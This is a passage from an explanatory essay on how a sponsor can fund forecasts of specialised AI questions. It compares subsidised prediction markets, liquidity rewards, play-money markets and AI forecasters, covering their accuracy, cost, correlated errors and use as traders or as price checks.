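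The organiser could instead assign two people to each question and pay them $25 each. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the average forecast would then rise from 0.48 to 0.70 times that of a single person's forecast.

A market maker has an advantage if the eight people know about only some of the questions, because they can ignore the rest and the sponsor loses nothing where the price doesn't move. If they trade on only 20 of the 200, the sponsor could keep b at 721 and expect to lose about $2,780. But the worst-case loss would be $100,000, so this suits only a sponsor who can cover that loss if the eight turn out to know more than expected.

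Writing and resolving questions may then cost more than the forecasts. If each question takes two hours at $50 an hour, 20 questions cost $2,000 and 200 cost $20,000, whatever the mechanism. Good questions can be worth more. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) awarded $3,000 for the ten best submitted by readers, an average of $300 each. Automation is cheaper. Metaculus runs two-week contests, with $1,000 in prizes, in which software writes and resolves about 60 questions. However, *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* warns that the results may be slightly noisier.

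A market maker can cost much less when the questions are linked. Suppose the 20 questions are 20 possible answers to one question, such as the quarter in which an AI first passes a certain test. One market maker can cover them all with a maximum loss of b ln 20, so the budget allows a b of 3,338. If 80% is the right probability for one answer, a trader who moves it there from 50% then earns $643 on average, instead of $139.

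If several of the events can happen together, there are about a million combinations. One market maker can cover them all for the same $10,000, with b still at 721. A poll about every pair would need 190 extra answers from each person. *ForecastBench* left linked questions out of its human surveys because expert forecasters are expensive. Eight traders wouldn't think about most of the combinations, but they could trade on the few links they know about.

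### Paying people to post offers

Sponsors can subsidise a double auction too. On Polymarket, anyone can add to the rewards that traders earn for keeping offers open. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* gives the example of a sponsor who deposits $1,000 and pays out $100 a day for ten days. According to van Haaster's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*, the sponsor can't withdraw the money later.

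Kalshi pays traders a total of $1 to $1,000 per market per day for posting offers, according to its *Liquidity Incentive Program*. It checks the order book every second and divides the reward according to the size and price of each trader's offers. If there are too few offers on either side, it pays nothing for that second.

These rewards pay traders for posting offers, whereas a logarithmic market maker's subsidy pays them for moving the price towards the truth. Suppose a sponsor spends $500 on rewards for one question over 180 days, or $2.78 a day. A trader offers to buy 200 contracts at 45 cents and sell 200 at 55. An expert who rightly believes the event is 80% likely buys all 200 and expects to make $50, less about $3.50 in fees. The trader needs 18 days of rewards to make up that expected loss, so they may withdraw their offers once an expert appears.

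The reward rules also affect how much information the money buys. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes a formula that gives more credit to offers near the midpoint and none to those beyond a set distance. Kalshi measures distance from a reference price based on the offers themselves. If only one person is posting offers, Kalshi's published formula appears to pay the full reward for a bid of 5 cents and an ask of 95 cents, from which a reader would learn almost nothing about the probability.

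The exchanges' own money goes mostly to popular subjects. In April 2026, Polymarket offered over $5 million for sport and esports, including $10,000 for each English Premier League match and $25 for each Argentine basketball game. Under its *Liquidity Provider Program*, Kalshi invites trading firms to bid for contracts that pay them to supply offers. In mid-2026, the program listed nine groups of markets, on subjects such as weather, oil, cryptocurrency and Donald Trump's statements, but none on AI.

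Large firms can negotiate more. The trading firm Jump was due to receive stakes in the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket for supplying offers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jump Trading Poised to Gain Stakes in Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026). But Baird-Remba (2026) reported in *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* that most professional market makers were holding back because of patchy trading and legal worries.

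Someone with enough at stake can still get an obscure contract traded. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Completes First Block Trade, Backed by Jump Trading* (2026) describes a contract that Kalshi created for a single hedge fund on the price at one California carbon auction. Jump took the other side of the fund's six-figure trade. A chip distributor worried about export controls might want a similar contract, but few AI questions have a customer like that.

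### Does the money have to be real?

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared the last prices before noon on game day for 208 American football games in autumn 2003. The prices came from TradeSports, a real-money exchange, and NewsFutures, which used play money. The NewsFutures players with the most play money could bid for a few prizes worth several hundred dollars.

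The real-money and play-money markets were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of about 0.219 and 0.218. Both did better than nearly all of the 1,947 people in a football forecasting contest.

The researchers suggest that two effects may cancel out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information. But on a play-money site, people get rich only by forecasting well, so the wealthiest traders there may deserve more influence than the wealthiest on a real-money exchange.

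The comparison provides little evidence about questions that need original research, as the researchers acknowledge. Each game attracted about 100 traders on NewsFutures, and newspapers and bookmakers had already studied the teams in detail. The two sites' prices also differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average, which left little room for one to be much more accurate.

*Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) gives further evidence from Hypermind, a play-money market that Servan-Schreiber launched in 2014. Hypermind pays $5,000 a year in prizes, in proportion to people's play-money profits, and has covered more than 1,000 questions. On four political surprises in 2016 and 2017, including Brexit and Trump's election, it was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, both real-money markets. But four events are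 too few to show a general advantage, and Servan-Schreiber has made his living from prediction markets like this one.

His example of a disease-forecasting poll is closer to a specialised AI question. Hypermind ran the poll before COVID-19 for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, with a prize budget of a few thousand dollars. About 500 public-health professionals joined dozens of Hypermind's best forecasters. The project's leader later told Congress that the group typically predicted outcomes correctly about three weeks ahead. The professionals already followed outbreaks for a living, so the prizes didn't have to pay for their training or much of their research.

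That suggests a way to reconcile this evidence with Hanson's argument. Reputation and small prizes may be enough to get people to share what they already know, as when METR's staff answered an informal poll, but getting someone to spend a week tracing chip shipments probably takes substantial pay. Even small rewards for accuracy can help, as they did in Karger and colleagues' experiment.

### When experts can't take the money

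If three of the eight informed people work for AI companies that forbid them to trade, raising b won't add their knowledge to the market price. Even in an unpaid poll, confidentiality rules would limit what they could reveal. Kalshi's rewards for posting offers also exclude users outside the United States.

Running a real-money market adds legal costs. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues note that many countries ban gambling or reserve it for the state, and that looking after customers' money costs far more than running the market software. Even established exchanges face more paperwork. *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US event contracts, signalled closer scrutiny of exchanges' filings for programmes that reward trading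 or posting offers. Legal advice on a private real-money market for eight specialists could use up much of a $10,000 budget, so play money with cash prizes or a paid poll is likely to be cheaper.

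## Can AI forecasters make up for missing people?

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a program that has it search for evidence, reason about the question and give a probability. The best of these systems now do about as well as top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and each forecast costs a few dollars. An organiser who knows only five specialists can therefore afford many AI forecasts, though combining ten may be little better than using one.

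### How accurate are AI forecasters?

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, consists of questions about events that haven't happened yet. Software generates half of them from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

Superforecasters were still ahead of AI models in October 2025. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were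 equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. On the questions from forecasting sites, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry were the first AI systems to rank above the superforecasters' median.

Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The institute has to estimate how those superforecasters would have done on 2026 questions, and it acknowledges that the estimate gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. The company sells superforecasters' services, but its objections are reasonable. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026 but doesn't seem to have published results by early December.

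Metaculus has a more recent comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, which avoids picking winners in hindsight. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), using the probability each team gave to the outcome that occurred.

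| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

According to Wilson, the summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The questions resolve within months, so the results are less informative about policy questions for 2030.

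People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, while the summer Cup was still running, a bot was in first place and AIs held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen but describes such contests as closer to exhibitions than to strict tests. By November, Alexander had concluded that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

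### What does an AI forecast cost?

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports paying the company FutureSearch $8 for a forecast. Its system consulted 212 sources in five minutes and gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Cheaper systems can also do well. The makers of the leading bots in Metaculus' autumn 2025 contest spent about $1.40 a question.

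At $8 each, monthly AI forecasts on 20 questions would cost $1,920 a year. On the same schedule, a $10,000 budget gave each of eight human forecasters only $5.20 per forecast. An AI could also update its forecasts whenever there was news, which would be useful for questions that specialists look at once a month.

### An AI as one more poll member

How much an AI adds to a panel depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the people. Suppose five people are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The variance of their average is then 0.52 of one person's. Now add an AI that is as accurate as each of them:

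| Who contributes to the average | Variance |
|---|---|
| Five people | 0.52 |
| Ten people | 0.46 |
| Five people and an AI whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with theirs | 0.50 |
| Five people and an AI whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with theirs | 0.44 |

Adding an AI that makes rather different mistakes from people would improve the combined forecast slightly more than adding five people. Its mistakes could differ if it finds evidence that people miss. De Neufville mentions that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. But top forecasters already use AI for research. If all five specialists asked the same model before answering, their average would already include its mistakes, and adding its own forecast would count them again.

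AI forecasters also make mistakes that few specialists would. They sometimes fail to open web pages, misapply probability or treat an open question as if it had already resolved. Using the median or capping the AI's forecast limits the effect of these mistakes.

### Why ten copies are not ten forecasters

AIs tend to make similar errors, which limits how much adding more of them can help. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, traded through a logarithmic market maker with b = 100. Each copy started with $100. In each run, the copies traded on 50 questions about common misconceptions, choosing between a right and a wrong answer over three rounds.

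The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. At that correlation, the average of ten forecasts has 73% of the variance of one forecast, compared with 10% for ten independent forecasters. Ten copies therefore reduce variance only as much as about 1.4 independent forecasters would, and adding more copies would help little. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5 to 40 copies.

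Different models were less correlated than copies of one model. The correlation across four model families was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference optimization, a training stage that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%. An organiser wouldn't want to avoid models trained this way, because one forecast from the model after this stage is likely to be worth more than several from the model before it.

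These numbers may not carry over to forecasting. The models were small, and questions built around popular misconceptions tend to produce the same mistake in everyone. People would also tend to miss the same hard questions, so some of the 0.70 isn't specific to AI. But the spring contest on Metaculus showed a similar pattern in forecasts of real events. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, mainly because they included weaker bots.

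More copies of an AI can even make a mixed panel worse. Adding the AI whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 with those of the five people above brought the variance down to 0.44. Adding ten copies of it as separate members, with a correlation of 0.7 among themselves, gives 0.47, because the copies then outweigh the people. Averaging the ten copies first and counting the result as one member gives 0.44 again. Extra money may be better spent on more reasoning. Metaculus tested eight pairs of bots that differed in how much reasoning the model did, and the version that did more reasoning won in all eight.

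Extremizing is risky here because copies that agree have little separate evidence, like Farah and Gabe when they read the same article. If ten copies all forecast 80% based on one article, even a modest multiplier of 1.5 raises the forecast to 89%. If the article is misleading and the right probability is 40%, extremizing increases the squared error from 0.16 to 0.24.

The agents in Begin and colleagues' markets were also overconfident. They typically stated 90% to 100% confidence, but a single copy was right only 70% of the time, so their forecasts needed to move towards 50%. An organiser can use resolved questions to learn the right adjustment. In two earlier Metaculus seasons, this kind of adjustment improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016. The number of copies that agree is a poor guide to the right adjustment.

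### An AI as a trader

A mistaken price can last for weeks when only five people trade, but an AI trader can watch the market all the time. If someone pushes a logarithmic market maker's price from 50% to 80%, an AI with its own estimate of 50% can push it back within minutes. To save money, a simple program could request a new forecast, which costs $8, only when the price moves or relevant news appears.

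AI traders can find mispriced contracts. Alexander met a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The AI had since used up most of the easy opportunities there.

AI traders find it harder to work out what other traders know from how they trade. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in 1,772 markets, each with three AI traders and a logarithmic market maker. The traders received different private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question. All the contracts were separable, so in theory rational traders should have reached the right answer. Eight models took part, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini.

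| Difficulty | Median final price of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Easy and medium | almost $1 |
| Hard | $0.73 |
| Very hard | $0.50 |

In the easiest markets, each trader had to work out only one other trader's clue, as Farah and Gabe do with the safety review and the chips. The hardest markets resembled a puzzle about dirty faces. Three people can see each other's faces but not their own, and they learn that at least one face is dirty. Anyone who sees two clean faces knows immediately that their own is dirty. If nobody speaks up, everyone can infer that at least two faces are dirty, and if nobody speaks up again, that all three are. Traders had to draw similar conclusions from the trades that others made or didn't make.

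Letting the AIs post messages didn't improve the prices, and neither did letting them trade for longer or telling them to think strategically. In 99% of the markets, their public messages were on average shorter than their private notes and left information out. More capable models helped mainly by keeping the price from approaching certainty for the wrong answer.

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models combined clues more often than before in the three easier versions. In the hardest, they did no better at finding the answer, but markets that would have been confidently wrong stayed near 50%. This still helps an organiser, because a 50% forecast does much less harm than a confident mistake. Newer models may do better. People also combine information poorly. Galanis cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental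 markets, in which prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information.

On real AI questions, several AI traders would mostly search the same public sources, so they would have little private information to combine. They could also take the profits that would have attracted a specialist. Suppose public evidence justifies 70%, and a specialist has good reason to believe 80%. With b = 100, the specialist expects to make $19.3 by moving the price from 50% to 80%, but only $2.6 if an AI has already moved it to 70%. It is efficient that the sponsor no longer pays people to read the news, but the specialist has less reason to take part. The sponsor would have to raise b to about 750 to restore the specialist's expected profit to $19.3.

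### Checking a suspicious price

Comparing a market price with a separate AI forecast can show whether the price looks odd. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, Manifold prices recovered faster when Metaculus had the same question. Most specialised questions have no match on Metaculus, but an organiser can buy an AI estimate for any of them.

The check fails if the AI relies on the price it is supposed to check. Suppose an AI would forecast 50% from the other evidence, but it sees Hugo's price of 80% and gives that price 90% of the weight, so it forecasts 77%. The organiser may take this as independent support for Hugo's price, and traders who see the AI's forecast have less reason to correct the price. If the organiser averages the market and the AI, they get 78.5%. They would have got 65% if the AI hadn't seen the price.

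AI forecasters may be copying market prices. Good Judgment cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to the system's explanation for one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Copying the price is sensible when thousands of people have set it, but it means that good results on popular questions may overstate how well an AI would do where no good price exists.

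An organiser can ask for the AI's forecast before showing it any price, and block forecasting sites from its searches. News articles quote market prices too, so someone should check the AI's sources. But without the price, the AI may miss something a trader knows privately. If the AI forecasts 50% and the market price is 80%, the organiser still has to find out whether the buyer was Hugo or an insider. Publishing both numbers lets readers see the disagreement. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) similarly presents forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, along with the AIs' reasoning. Its forecasts have different dates, however, so news between those dates can produce a gap that looks like a disagreement.

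### AI forecasts of AI

Alexander reports that AI forecasters, like the top human forecasters, have underestimated AI progress. One example is the forecast of a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Some experts don't think forecasters generally underestimate AI progress, but this miss suggests that adding AIs to a panel may not remove the error its members share.

Part of the cause may be how people build these systems. Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most elections and treaties, but it could lead a bot to expect too little from next year's models. A language model's training data also end some months before people use the model, so without a good search it may underestimate what AI can already do.

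Agreement between AI forecasters is weak evidence that they are right on a question like this. Alexander got forecasts from two systems on a US–China treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander wasn't persuaded, because the question is unlike those used to test these systems, and because AI experts have sometimes predicted the field better than superforecasters. Alexander also supports the treaty campaign and admits that rejecting the forecasts looks bad.

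Policy questions are often conditional, such as how fast AI will advance if the US restricts computing power. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions around late 2025, the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander in November 2026 that AIs were probably still worse than top superforecasters on such questions, and a new test was under way.

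AIs could eventually have an advantage on such questions because they can consider many more combinations of factors than people can. To isolate the effect of a policy, an organiser has to hold constant whatever might have led to it, such as the earlier pace of AI progress. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is more than any panel would forecast, though an AI could forecast them all. The institute is testing this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

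An AI forecaster can't find out what a laboratory has kept private, however much computing it uses. It can read everything METR has published in a few minutes, but it can't find out which model METR tested last week or why a company has delayed a release. The only source for such information is still specialists who know it and are allowed to share it. An AI can save them time by doing the public research, as long as they give their own forecasts before they see the AI's forecast.

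The AI's forecast can also serve as the starting point for extremizing, a role AlexMennen suggested for well-calibrated generalists. If the AI's forecast represents public knowledge, the gap between it and the specialists' forecast reflects what they know beyond that. For the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, using a multiplier of 1.53, extremizing the experts' average of 24.6% away from 50% lowers it to 15%, but extremizing it away from the superforecasters' 9.7% raises it to 37%. The higher figure was better because all four results happened. However, they may all reflect the same surprise, and on a question where the specialists are the ones who are wrong, this method would make their error larger.
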